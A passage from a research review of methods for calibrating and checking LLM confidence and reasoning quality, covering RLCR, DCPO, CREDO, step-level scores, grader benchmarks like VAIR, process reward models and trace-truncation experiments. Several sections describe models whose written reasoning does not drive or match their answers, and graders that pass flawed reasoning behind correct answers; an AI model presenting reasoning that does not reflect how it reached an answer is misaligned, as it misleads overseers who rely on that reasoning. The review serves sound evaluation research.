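RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost about one point of accuracy. It also beat the separate classifier on the other datasets, although its ECE there was still high, at 0.21. But the probability of the answer tokens ranked HotpotQA answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.72. On mathematics, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at nearly equal accuracy, but two separate classifiers matched that ECE and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67.

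Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Adding such an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. These results come from outputs averaging about 90 to 250 tokens, much shorter than the reasoning traces of current large reasoning models.

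### DCPO

In RLCR, one reward covers both the answer and the confidence, so a bad confidence estimate can discourage the reasoning that came before it. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident, because training for accuracy tends to raise confidence while training for calibration is meant to lower it. Their main calculation of the calibration gradient holds the model's accuracy fixed, but better accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and success, so the conflict may be weaker than the calculation implies.

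DCPO, the proposed alternative, rewards the two parts of the output separately. The reasoning tokens are rewarded only for a correct answer, and the confidence tokens only for being close to a target. The target combines the trace's own correctness with the success rate of all traces sampled for the question. If six of eight traces are correct and both components of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a correct trace and 0.375 for an incorrect one.

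Ma and colleagues used each method to train Qwen3-8B, again with its reasoning mode off. The table shows averages over five mathematics and three coding benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE | Code: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4%, 0.372 | 51.4%, 0.287 |
| RLCR | 56.5%, 0.139 | 48.2%, 0.186 |
| DCPO | 60.8%, 0.128 | 51.5%, 0.175 |

DCPO was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR, and its main advantage is accuracy. The correctness-only model solved 60.4% of the mathematics problems when it did not have to state a confidence and 57.4% when it did. RLCR loses about one point of accuracy against the second figure, which is the like-for-like comparison. When Ma and colleagues stopped separating the rewards in DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which is the best evidence that separate rewards help.

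In theory, the confidence reward can encourage overconfidence. It penalises the absolute distance from the target, so the best response is the median of the possible targets, not the mean. If 70% of traces for a question are correct and the model cannot tell which, the targets with equal weights are 0.85 for correct traces and 0.35 for incorrect ones. The median is 0.85, whereas a squared penalty would favour the mean, 0.70. Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a squared penalty.

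### CREDO

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps DCPO's separate rewards and mixed target but does not have the model write its confidence as a number. In the paper's tests, models trained only for correctness, models trained with RLCR and models trained with DCPO all used the equivalent of fewer than ten distinct confidence levels, and right and wrong answers often had the same level.

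Sampling the number also adds noise. If the right confidence is 0.7 and a model outputs 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, its average is correct but its expected squared error is 0.04. And because the number is drawn at random, training cannot directly calculate how a small change in the network would change it.

Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, that have no other use. After the answer, it reads the scores z_H and z_L that the network assigns to them and computes

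$$c = \sigma(z_H - z_L)$$

The result can take any value between 0 and 1 and involves no sampling. Training can therefore reduce the squared distance between c and the target directly, which also avoids the problem with the median. CREDO then uses the confidence to improve the answers, by giving more weight in training to traces whose outcome differs most from c, such as confident errors. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared, in both mathematics and code.

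The mixed target still affects what the score means. Fan and colleagues prove that the best possible value of c lies between the probability that the trace is correct and the model's success rate on the question. With equal weights and eight traces per question, a trace with a 20% chance of being correct, on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, should receive a score of about 0.51. Lowering the weight on the success rate would bring the score closer to 0.20 but make the training signal noisier.

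## Studies that grade the reasoning as well as the answer

The scores covered so far mostly predict whether the final answer is correct. In a few studies from 2025 and 2026, people or language models also graded the written reasoning, which makes it possible to check whether confident traces are better reasoned. The result depends partly on the grader, because graders often accept flawed steps that end in a correct answer.

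### Reasoning quality in the most confident traces

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The problems came from six benchmarks covering arithmetic, algebra, competition maths, science and common sense. The team measured a trace's confidence as the average probability of its least probable 10% of tokens, which is close to averaged sequence likelihood. Using the mean log-probability of the whole trace instead barely changed the final ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.983).

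For each model and benchmark, they pooled the traces for all problems, ranked them by confidence and divided the top half into five bands. GPT-4o-mini then graded 50 traces from each band, giving 1 to 5 points on each of four criteria. These were faithfulness (no contradictions or unexplained leaps), coherence (each step leads naturally to the next), utility (each step helps and the calculations are right) and factuality (the claims are true and fit the problem). If s_d is the grade on criterion d, the reasoning score is

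$$100 \times \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d=1}^{4}\frac{s_d-1}{4}$$

Grades of 5, 4, 4 and 5 give a score of 87.5. The Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS) is the average score of the graded traces among the most confident 10%. The table shows the FRS, the same average for the most confident 50%, and the accuracy of the final answers in both groups.

| Model | Reasoning score, top 50% | Reasoning score, top 10% | Accuracy, top 50% | Accuracy, top 10% |
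|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.7 | 88.5 | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 72.2 | 79.9 | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 76.3 | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| Phi-4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 49.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5 | 68.1 | 60.8% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.7 | 63.1 | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 76.9 | 73.8 | 56.6% | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 81.5 | 69.7 | 80.8% | 79.3% |
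| Gemma-7B | 40.1 | 26.3 | 24.7% | 15.1% |

The most confident traces had better reasoning scores in six models and worse ones in three, so a high token probability does not reliably indicate better reasoning. Reasoning scores can also diverge widely from accuracy. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident answers were correct slightly more often than those of the 7B DeepSeek model, but its reasoning score was almost 19 points lower.

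However, reasoning scores and accuracy moved in the same direction in all nine models, so much of the change in reasoning scores may come from the change in accuracy. A solution with a wrong answer usually contains a mistake, and the judge had access to the reference answer. Comparing only traces with correct answers would separate changes in reasoning quality from changes in accuracy.

Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy fell by 1.5 points, too little to explain the 11.8-point fall in its reasoning score. Pathak and colleagues traced the fall in reasoning score to repetition. In one example, the model correctly divided 249 pages by 3 days to get 83 pages a day, then repeated phrases about producing the final answer for about 8,600 characters. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the trace had a higher confidence score than 96% of the others. GPT-4o-mini gave it 5 for factuality but only 2 for faithfulness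 and 1 each for utility and coherence.

Every step of that division is valid, so the rubric measures something broader than reasoning validity. In another trace, a model computing the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 first got 4, found that a second method gave a different result, and settled on the correct value, 12. The trace received 2 on all four criteria. A grader checking only validity might accept it, because the model withdrew the false step. Large reasoning models often revise their work in this way, and they lose points for it under this rubric.

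Pooling traces from many problems also mixes the quality of a trace with the difficulty of its problem. To avoid this, Pathak and colleagues ran a separate test on 50 questions per model and benchmark, comparing the most confident of the 16 traces with a random other trace for the same question. The most confident trace had a better average reasoning score in four of the nine models, by up to 7.6 points, and a worse one in the other five, by up to 13.4 points for Phi-4-Reasoning. Averaged over all nine models, choosing the most confident trace lowered the reasoning score by 2.6 points.

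The cause of these differences between models is unclear. Pathak and colleagues say that the models whose scores rose under tighter filtering had all gone through reinforcement learning, and they call the pattern suggestive. But the two DeepSeek models learned to reason by fine-tuning on traces from a larger model, so reinforcement learning could have affected them only indirectly.

The team also proposes FRS as a way to rank models, and the 1.5B DeepSeek model rises from eighth place by accuracy to second by FRS. Part of that rise comes from an oddly low accuracy score on AQuA, a five-option algebra test. The model scored 11.0% when it always chose the most likely token, below the 20% expected from guessing, but 42.1% with sampling. It ranks sixth if its accuracy with sampling is used instead.

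### Agreement as the filter

Pathak and colleagues repeated the ranking of models with self-consistency across the 16 samples as the filter. The new ranking correlated at 0.80 with the old one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from fifth to second, Qwen3-4B fell from third to sixth, and Phi-4-Reasoning rose from sixth to fourth. Phi-4-Reasoning's rise makes sense because repeating a phrase raises a trace's token probabilities without changing how many other samples share its answer.

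The evidence for this version is limited. The team reused the existing grades, so only about 10 to 46 graded traces per model and benchmark fell in the group with the most agreement. They argue that the resulting noise makes 0.80 an underestimate. But all the graded traces came from the top half by token probability, so the agreement filter was applied only to traces that had already passed the probability filter. That overlap could make the two rankings look more alike than they are.

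The test also compares models rather than traces, so it does not show whether traces with more agreement are better reasoned. Agreement cannot rank two traces that reach the same answer to the same question, as the four-trace example showed, so any link between agreement and validity must come from differences between answers or between questions.

### Confidence for individual steps

A score for a whole trace cannot show where the reasoning goes wrong. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) score each step, and they argue that the step's probability is the wrong basis for the score. A model may assign a high probability to a false step that follows a common misconception, or a low probability to a valid step because its approach or wording is unusual.

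They instead measure how well a step matches other solutions that reached the correct answer. They sample 20 traces per question, use the reference answer to find the correct ones, and look for steps that those traces share. NIBS, the simpler of their two methods, compares the meaning of a step with that of the steps in each correct trace and averages the results across traces.

The other method, GIBS, also considers how steps depend on one another. It represents a trace as a graph of intermediate results and the operations that connect them. An algorithm then finds the largest part that the graph has in common with each correct trace. If S is the set of correct traces, the consensus value of step j is

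$$m_j = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}\mathbf{1}[\text{step } j \text{ is in the part shared with trace } k]$$

A small neural network learns to predict these values from the text of the steps and the structure of the graph. Its training loss has one term that pulls each prediction towards m_j and another that pushes it towards 0 or 1. After training on 2,000 traces, the network can score a new trace without a reference answer.

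Suppose 15 of 20 traces correctly find that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and 12 of those 15 compute the remainder 147. That step has a consensus value of 12/15, or 0.8. Another trace factorises the numbers into 3² × 7 × 17 and 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, then correctly takes the lowest power of each shared prime. If no other trace does this, its steps get a value of at most 1/15, or about 0.07.

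The method therefore also penalises unusual valid steps, although it was designed partly to avoid this. Liu and colleagues write that a creative step can score highly if it appears in at least one verified trace, but both of their formulas average over all the correct traces. The method can also make the opposite error, giving the false principle about shared primes a high score if most of the traces that reach 21 use it.

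The consensus scores still identified wrong steps much better than token probabilities did. The team tested three models on GSM8K, competition maths problems and MoreHopQA, whose questions require several linked facts. The table summarises the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect steps across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Step score | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability of the step | 0.390 | 0.25–0.51 |
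| Probability the model assigns to "true" when asked about the step | 0.498 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Token entropy | 0.523 | 0.41–0.61 |
| NIBS, best of four versions | 0.612 | 0.49–0.75 |
| GIBS | 0.687 | 0.58–0.81 |

GIBS had the highest AUROC in seven of the nine combinations. Mean log-probability had an AUROC below 0.5 in eight, so more probable steps were more often wrong. One possible reason is that a model's later steps carry an earlier mistake forward and are easy to predict from the text before them. However, GIBS was not well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.19 for token entropy.

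Gathering the correct traces requires reference answers, which may not exist for a new kind of task. Liu and colleagues tried using the majority answer instead, which carries the errors of self-consistency over to the step scores. On MoreHopQA, AUROC fell only from 0.662 to 0.661 for Phi-4-Reasoning, but from 0.647 to 0.573 for Llama-3.1-8B. The traces selected by majority vote overlapped with the correct ones by about 80% for Phi-4-Reasoning and 28% for Llama.

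Step scores can also help a model correct itself. The team asked a model to retry MoreHopQA questions it had answered wrongly. When the model was told its answer was wrong and also given confidence scores for its steps, it corrected up to 13.5% more answers than when it was only told the answer was wrong. This experiment relied on knowing in advance which answers were wrong.

The models in these experiments wrote their reasoning in a template of sub-questions and short results, which made the graphs easy to extract. The team also tested both methods on PRM800K, a collection of free-form GPT-4 solutions with human marks on every step, and reported strong results. Both kinds of solution are shorter and backtrack less often than a typical large reasoning model's trace.

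### Scoring the whole solution or each step

*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared scoring a whole solution once with scoring each step separately. For step-level scoring, the evaluator receives everything up to the current step but scores only that step. The lowest confidence score among the steps determines whether the solution is flagged, so a long solution can be flagged for one bad step even if most of it is sound.

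An 11-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on two tasks. In GSM8K, it took about five steps per problem, writing a formula at each step and sending it to a calculator. In CoQA, it answered a series of questions about a passage, averaging 13.5 per conversation. GPT-5 labelled the steps by comparing them with reference solutions. The table shows AUROC for detecting errors.

| Evaluator | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
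|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama, asked to evaluate | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked to evaluate | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Llama, trained as a classifier | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Token-probability score | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

Step-level scoring helped every method on CoQA, but the "steps" of a CoQA conversation are answers to different questions, so the improvement comes from finding a wrong answer in a long list rather than a faulty inference. On GSM8K, which involves reasoning, step-level scoring helped three methods and hurt three. The token-probability score fell to 0.395, which Mavi and colleagues attribute to the calculator's output disturbing the model's probabilities.

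The study also analyzed separately the 60 of 879 GSM8K test cases in which the solution had a correct answer but at least one flawed step. In one, the model invented ages of 5 and 15 for two people, but the answer was still correct because the question needed only the sum of their ages. Stated confidence detected only 5% of these flawed solutions when given for the whole solution and none when given for each step. Step-level scoring raised the trained classifier's detection rate from 37% to 60% but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 50% to 30%.

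Even the best method therefore missed 24 of the 60 flawed solutions. These figures also lack corresponding false-alarm rates, so a method could have improved partly by flagging more solutions overall, whether flawed or correct.

### Graders and correct answers

All of these results rely on a grader that can recognise a bad step. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built the VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning") dataset to test this ability. They introduced flaws into sound solutions to maths problems while keeping the correct final answer. A grader that solves the problem itself and compares answers will therefore miss every flaw.

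The 1,001 solutions contain four kinds of flaw, in roughly equal numbers. In some, the team removed a fact from the question, so the solution relies on a fact the question no longer states. In others, the team deleted an essential step, and in a third group it shuffled the steps. For the rest, a language model wrote circular arguments that assert the answer in elaborate language without deriving it.

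Sun and colleagues gave nine frontier reasoning models instructions and examples and had them grade the solutions from 0 to 3. They counted a grade as correct if a flawed solution got less than 3 or a sound one got 3. They gave the same task to 195 people and a similar one to four specialised judging models, three of which were process reward models.

| Grader | Sound steps, correct answer | Flawed steps, wrong answer | Flawed steps, correct answer |
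|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models | 90.5% or more | 97.4% or more | 25.2% to 83.4% |
| Four judging models | 79.3% to 89.8% | 69.5% to 93.8% | 41.6% to 67.8% |
| 195 people | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the nine models, at 83.4%. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and o1, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, scored 25.2%. Each of the nine could solve at least 94.7% of the same problems. They caught most circular arguments but did poorly at catching missing steps. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution to a problem about a toy collection, crediting the student with an equation the student had never written.

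Some of the disagreement may come from different standards. One solution to a problem about a 60-mile bicycle trip finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the distance between stops without showing the subtraction of 15. Many teachers would accept this as a skipped line. A shuffled solution can also contain only true statements. The instructions required graders to penalise such flaws, so giving full marks was an error in this test, but a less serious one than accepting a circular argument.

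People were 6.3 percentage points worse at grading the flawed solutions with correct answers than at solving problems. The gap was at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5 and at least 43 for GPT-5. However, the people worked only on grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder competition problems. Despite its larger gap, Claude Fable 5 caught more of the flaws than the people did and rejected fewer of the sound solutions (at most 9.5%, compared with 16.9%).

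### Changing the answer inside the network

To test whether a correct answer causes graders to overlook flaws, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal activations with those from a different input. They started with flawed solutions that an open-weight model had accepted. In a copy of each solution, they raised the correct final answer by 1, then ran the model on the copy and recorded its activations at the answer tokens. They then reran the model on the original solution, substituting the recorded activations.

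The model now received the original text but processed the answer as if it were the wrong number. When the team patched every layer, the verdict changed from valid to invalid in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing the answer in the text changed it in 51% to 87% of cases. The answer's internal representation therefore strongly affects the grade, even though the preceding steps are the same.

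A model can change its verdict without finding the original flaw. It could reject the patched solution just because the altered answer does not match the correct one. The altered answer also conflicts with the calculation that leads to it, and this new, more obvious error could explain the effect too.

The team also trained probes to read from the activations whether the model represented a solution as valid. A probe for gpt-oss-20b was about 89% accurate on solutions that the model had graded correctly, but worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. This probe was trained only on cases where the model's verdict was correct, so it may have learned to predict the verdict, which would make it fail on the accepted flaws. A probe trained on all the groups, including cases the model had misjudged, also did little better than chance on the accepted flaws, which is better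 evidence that the model did not represent them.

### Process reward models as judges

Process reward models should have an advantage on this test because developers train them to evaluate steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gives each step a probability of being valid, and Sun and colleagues counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5. The model rejected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with correct answers. It caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps.

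One likely reason is that the model judges each step too much in isolation. A line such as "12 + 8 = 20" is still true in a shuffled solution, and a step can be correct even when the steps before it are missing. The model has to compare the line with the earlier text to detect that it does not follow.

Sun and colleagues also suspect the training labels. To avoid paying people to mark steps, developers often have a language model continue a partial solution many times, then label the latest step by the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. If a solution states the false principle about shared primes for 1071 and 462, nearly every continuation will still reach 21, so the false step gets a label close to 1. A capable model may also notice a mistake and recover from it, which likewise gives the faulty step a high label. These labels measure whether a correct answer is still likely,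 which is closer to answer correctness than to reasoning validity.

Pathak and colleagues found another limitation when they scored their maths traces with a different process reward model, Math-Shepherd. Over all traces, its ranking of the nine models barely correlated with FRS (0.15). Phi-4-Reasoning ranked first under Math-Shepherd and eighth under FRS because it repeated lines that were each valid on their own. When both methods scored only the most confident traces, the correlation rose to 0.78. Process reward models and rubric judges can therefore differ in their criteria for good reasoning, so their scores can differ even when neither makes a mistake.

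### Judges that see the reference answer

Graders in the VAIR tests had to work out the correct answer themselves, whereas GPT-4o-mini received it with every trace it graded for FRS. GPT-4o-mini is also older and weaker than the frontier models that missed many of the VAIR flaws. It probably gave some flawed traces high grades because their answers matched the reference, and it may have been too harsh on sound steps in traces that ended in a wrong answer.

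Such a bias towards correct answers would make reasoning scores follow accuracy, and they did follow it in all nine models when Pathak and colleagues kept only the most confident traces. The bias would also exaggerate any link between confidence and reasoning quality in models whose confidence predicts correct answers. The low scores for Phi-4-Reasoning are more reliable, because the bias would have raised them.

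The checks on the judge do not rule out this bias. Its grades had a correlation of 0.73 with those of ten human annotators, and 78% were within one point of the human grade, but the annotators also saw the reference answer and so could share the bias. A better check would have the judge grade the same traces with the reference answer hidden, then with a wrong answer in its place. The size of any change in the grades would measure the bias.

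In their stepwise study, Mavi and colleagues reviewed 100 of GPT-5's labelled samples per dataset and found more than 96% of the labels correct. But at the study's rate, a random set of 100 GSM8K solutions would include only about seven with a correct answer and flawed steps, so GPT-5 could mislabel many of these cases and still have high overall accuracy. GPT-5 missed 48.4% of the flaws in VAIR, although its task in the stepwise study should have been easier because Mavi and colleagues supplied reference steps. The true number of flawed solutions with correct answers could be higher than 60.

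Even a perfect grader would judge only the written reasoning. If a model had fixed its answer before writing that reasoning, the text may reveal little about how the model reached the answer.

### A guarantee for the answer and the reasoning together

Another approach gives the user a small set of responses and guarantees how often the set contains a good one. It uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026) extends conformal prediction to reasoning with a method called CoRAP, which aims to produce a set containing at least one response with both a correct answer and valid reasoning.

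CoRAP samples up to 16 responses to a question and applies three thresholds to the likelihood scores from the theory section. It keeps a response if the mean log-probability of its tokens is above λ₁. It stops sampling once the best response in the set has a mean log-probability above λ₂ and an answer probability, given its trace, above λ₃. The guarantee does not depend on how well these scores measure validity, though bad scores make the sets larger or the target impossible to meet.

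The thresholds come from a calibration set of n questions with known answers. For each combination of thresholds λ, CoRAP counts the questions for which the set contains no acceptable response. If that number is F(λ) and the target failure rate is α, it computes

$$p_\lambda = \Pr\bigl(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le F(\lambda)\bigr)$$

A small value means that so few failures would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above α. CoRAP keeps only the combinations whose values are small enough after correcting for testing many at once. From these, it picks the one whose sets are smallest on average. If no combination passes, the method abstains.

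For example, with 1,500 calibration questions, a true failure rate equal to the target of 0.3 would produce about 450 failures. A combination with 440 failures has a p-value of about 0.3, which is weak evidence, while one with 400 has a p-value of about 0.003. If there are 50 combinations and the allowed chance of a mistaken choice, ε, is 0.2, the simplest correction sets the cut-off at 0.2/50 = 0.004, so only the combination with 400 failures passes.

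The resulting theorem bounds the failure rate on new questions at α, with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of calibration questions. It assumes that the calibration and new questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that responses are sampled independently between questions. A change of subject or difficulty breaks the first assumption. The failure rate is an average over questions, so it can be far higher on hard ones. The guarantee also does not identify which response in the set is good.

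The experiments tested models with 3 to 11 billion parameters on two datasets of questions about images, CLEVR-Math and ScienceQA. In the main tests, the observed failure rates stayed below their targets, but those targets were lenient, between 0.3 and 0.5, and some further tests allowed failure rates of up to 0.8. With a target of 0.4, one model's response sets on CLEVR-Math contained an average of 2.76 responses.

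The weakest part of CoRAP is its definition of valid reasoning. CoRAP needs a reference explanation for each calibration question, though not labels for individual steps. A trace counts as valid if its ROUGE-L score against that explanation is above 0.2. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. If a trace copies a ten-word explanation but gets one number wrong, nine words still match, so the trace scores 0.9 and counts as valid.

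Sound reasoning can also fail this test because it is long. ROUGE-L usually combines the share of the reference that appears in the trace with the share of the trace that appears in the reference. A trace more than nine times as long as the reference therefore scores below 0.2, even if it contains every word of the reference in order. Traces of thousands of tokens would often be that long relative to a short worked solution.

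Li and colleagues note that a different verifier could replace ROUGE-L, and the theorem would still hold for whatever that verifier accepts. A guarantee about real validity would also have to account for the verifier's errors. Let δ be the share of questions for which the set contains at least one accepted trace with a correct answer, but none of these traces is valid. The true failure rate is then at most α + δ. If α is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, up to half of the sets could lack a sound solution. Measuring δ requires a grader that can recognise flawed steps behind a correct answer, which even the best models in the VAIR tests could not do reliably.

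## Experiments that cut, resample or alter the trace

A confidence score can predict correct answers even if the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Suppose a model can tell from the question alone that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, but still writes several thousand tokens that end in 21. Its stated confidence may be high and its samples may all agree, but neither comes from the trace. To find out whether the trace matters, researchers have to change it and check whether the answer or the confidence changes. Four studies from April to June 2026 did this by cutting traces short, regenerating parts of them or inserting errors. Such tests can show that an answer depends on the text before it, but not that the text is valid, since an answer can depend on a false step.

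### Confidence at successive cuts

In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each cut they prompted the model to answer immediately, sampled several answers, and recorded the share that matched the answer from the full trace. If the share climbs from 0.1 to 1 as the model is given more of the trace, the reasoning is contributing to the answer. If the share is already near 1 at the first cut, the model had its answer before it wrote any reasoning, which they call premature confidence.

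They sorted traces into two groups by the Spearman correlation between this share and the position of the cut. A trace counts as prematurely confident if the correlation is below 0.4, and as gradual otherwise. This rule measures whether confidence rises, not how high it starts. A trace whose share rises steadily from 0.90 to 1.00 has a correlation of 1 and counts as gradual, although the model nearly always had its final answer from the start.

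The team then used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws by breaking each trace into single statements and checking whether each one matched the question and followed from earlier statements. The flaws included misread questions, ignored evidence, unsupported claims, contradictions, and final answers that conflicted with the reasoning. The traces came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, on questions about common sense (CSQA), graduate science (GPQA), law school admission (LSAT) and multi-step stories (MuSR).

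| Benchmark | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, gradual | Traces with a flaw, premature | Traces with a flaw, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Gai and colleagues say that premature confidence strongly predicts flawed reasoning, but the difference in flaw counts is large only on CSQA. On MuSR it is small and reverses at some other cut-offs for the correlation. The counts are also per trace rather than per statement, so longer traces have more chances to contain flaws.

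Wrong answers account for part of the difference, but some association remains when the answer is right. Among correct answers on CSQA, 10.0% of prematurely confident traces had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the others. On GPQA the rates were 71.4% and 56.8%. This is a correlation across different questions, and cutting a trace shows whether the later text changed the answer, but not whether early confidence caused the flaws. A type of question that is likely to prompt a quick guess could produce both the early confidence and the flaws.

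The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning, as one would expect if the text had no influence on the answer. In one CSQA trace, the model had to choose something that committing murder could prevent. It reasoned that murder leads to jail rather than preventing it, then answered "go to jail".

The team's main example of this flaw is less convincing. In the question, James thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and the model must pick the idea he might not like. It reasons in the trace that he would probably favour "control model", then answers "manual". Ruling out an idea that James would favour is sound, so o3-mini seems to have flagged a consistent answer. When the team used DeepSeek-R1 as the auditor instead, the gap on CSQA narrowed to 30.0% against 20.4%. On the other three benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 found a flaw in nearly every trace, so the share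 of flawed traces was uninformative.

### Training for gradual confidence

Gai and colleagues also built a training method that rewards confidence for rising during the trace. It uses six cuts and compares the early answers with the reference answer instead of the model's own final answer. If c_k is the share of correct answers at cut k, the method subtracts the following penalty from the usual reinforcement learning signal:

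$$P = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

The constant η sets the strength of the penalty. For shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the sum is −0.65, so the trace gets a bonus. The sum is 0 if the early answers are right at every cut or wrong at every cut, so only the ordinary reward for a correct final answer separates those two cases. The method needs reference answers but no labels for individual steps.

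The largest gain came on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On a hard version, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B was 19.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 61.1% with the penalty. Some of this gain comes from giving partial credit to failed traces that passed through the right answer. When the team applied the penalty only to correct traces, which removes that credit, the gain was 24 points instead of 42. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. On science questions, three Qwen3 models gained 2.9 to 5.8 points.

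Flawed traces also became rarer among those with correct answers, falling from 23.5% to 9.2% on hard Countdown and from 58.3% to 43.4% on science questions with the smallest Qwen3 model. This is better evidence about reasoning than the accuracy gains, although it relies on the same auditor. Another test added a misleading hint to competition maths problems. The trained model mentioned the hint in 22.2% of its traces, compared with 15.2% after ordinary training, so most traces still left it out.

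A smaller Countdown test with 100 traces is harder to interpret because it uses the reference answer. At a cut-off of 0.5, flaws appeared in 37.3% of prematurely confident traces and 11.8% of gradual ones. But a trace that never gets near the reference answer has a share close to zero at every cut, so it can count as prematurely confident without showing early confidence. Among traces with correct answers, the rates were 13.3% and 6.2%, and the second is one trace out of 16.

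### Regenerating the end of a trace

A model may guess when an unusual prompt forces it to answer immediately. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) let the model finish its reasoning instead. They keep the first 75% of a trace's tokens and regenerate the rest once. If the original and regenerated endings give the same answer, that answer's prefix consistency is 1. If the answers differ, each gets 0.5.

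The team tested five open-weight reasoning models on science olympiad questions and three maths competitions. Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, though the difference varied greatly. The table gives four examples, along with tail confidence, the DeepConf score for the end of a trace, for comparison.

| Model and benchmark | Correct answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back | AUROC, prefix consistency | AUROC, tail confidence |
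|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.719 | 0.565 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.669 | 0.703 |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.537 | 0.494 |

These AUROC values compare traces for the same problem. Since an original answer can score only 1 or 0.5, the AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two return rates. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, ahead of stated confidence and several scores based on token probabilities. The comparison omits trace length, which matched or beat DeepConf's scores in Mallappa's audit.

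It also leaves out agreement, and some of the signal may be agreement in another form. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. If the regenerated ending did not depend on the first part of the trace, it would still reproduce a correct answer 60% of the time and a given wrong answer 10% of the time. That alone would produce an AUROC of 0.75.

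The voting results suggest that the first part of a trace carries some information about correctness beyond how common its answer is. Iwase and colleagues weight each vote by a power of its prefix consistency. When the power is three, an answer that comes back after the ending is resampled has a weight of 1, and any other answer has a weight of 1/8. If the endings ignored the earlier text, weighted voting would, with enough samples, choose the same winners as plain voting. In several cases, however, it did better than plain voting with its full pool of samples. For Ministral3-14B, weighted voting reached 17.3% on the science questions and 74.0% on the Brumo maths competition, while plain voting levelled off at 14.2% and 69.8%.

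A simple case shows how weighting can rescue a correct answer that is in the minority. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the correct one has probability p. Pairs of endings that disagree give each answer the same weight, so they cancel out. In the long run, the correct answer wins if

$$p\, r_C > (1-p)\, r_W$$

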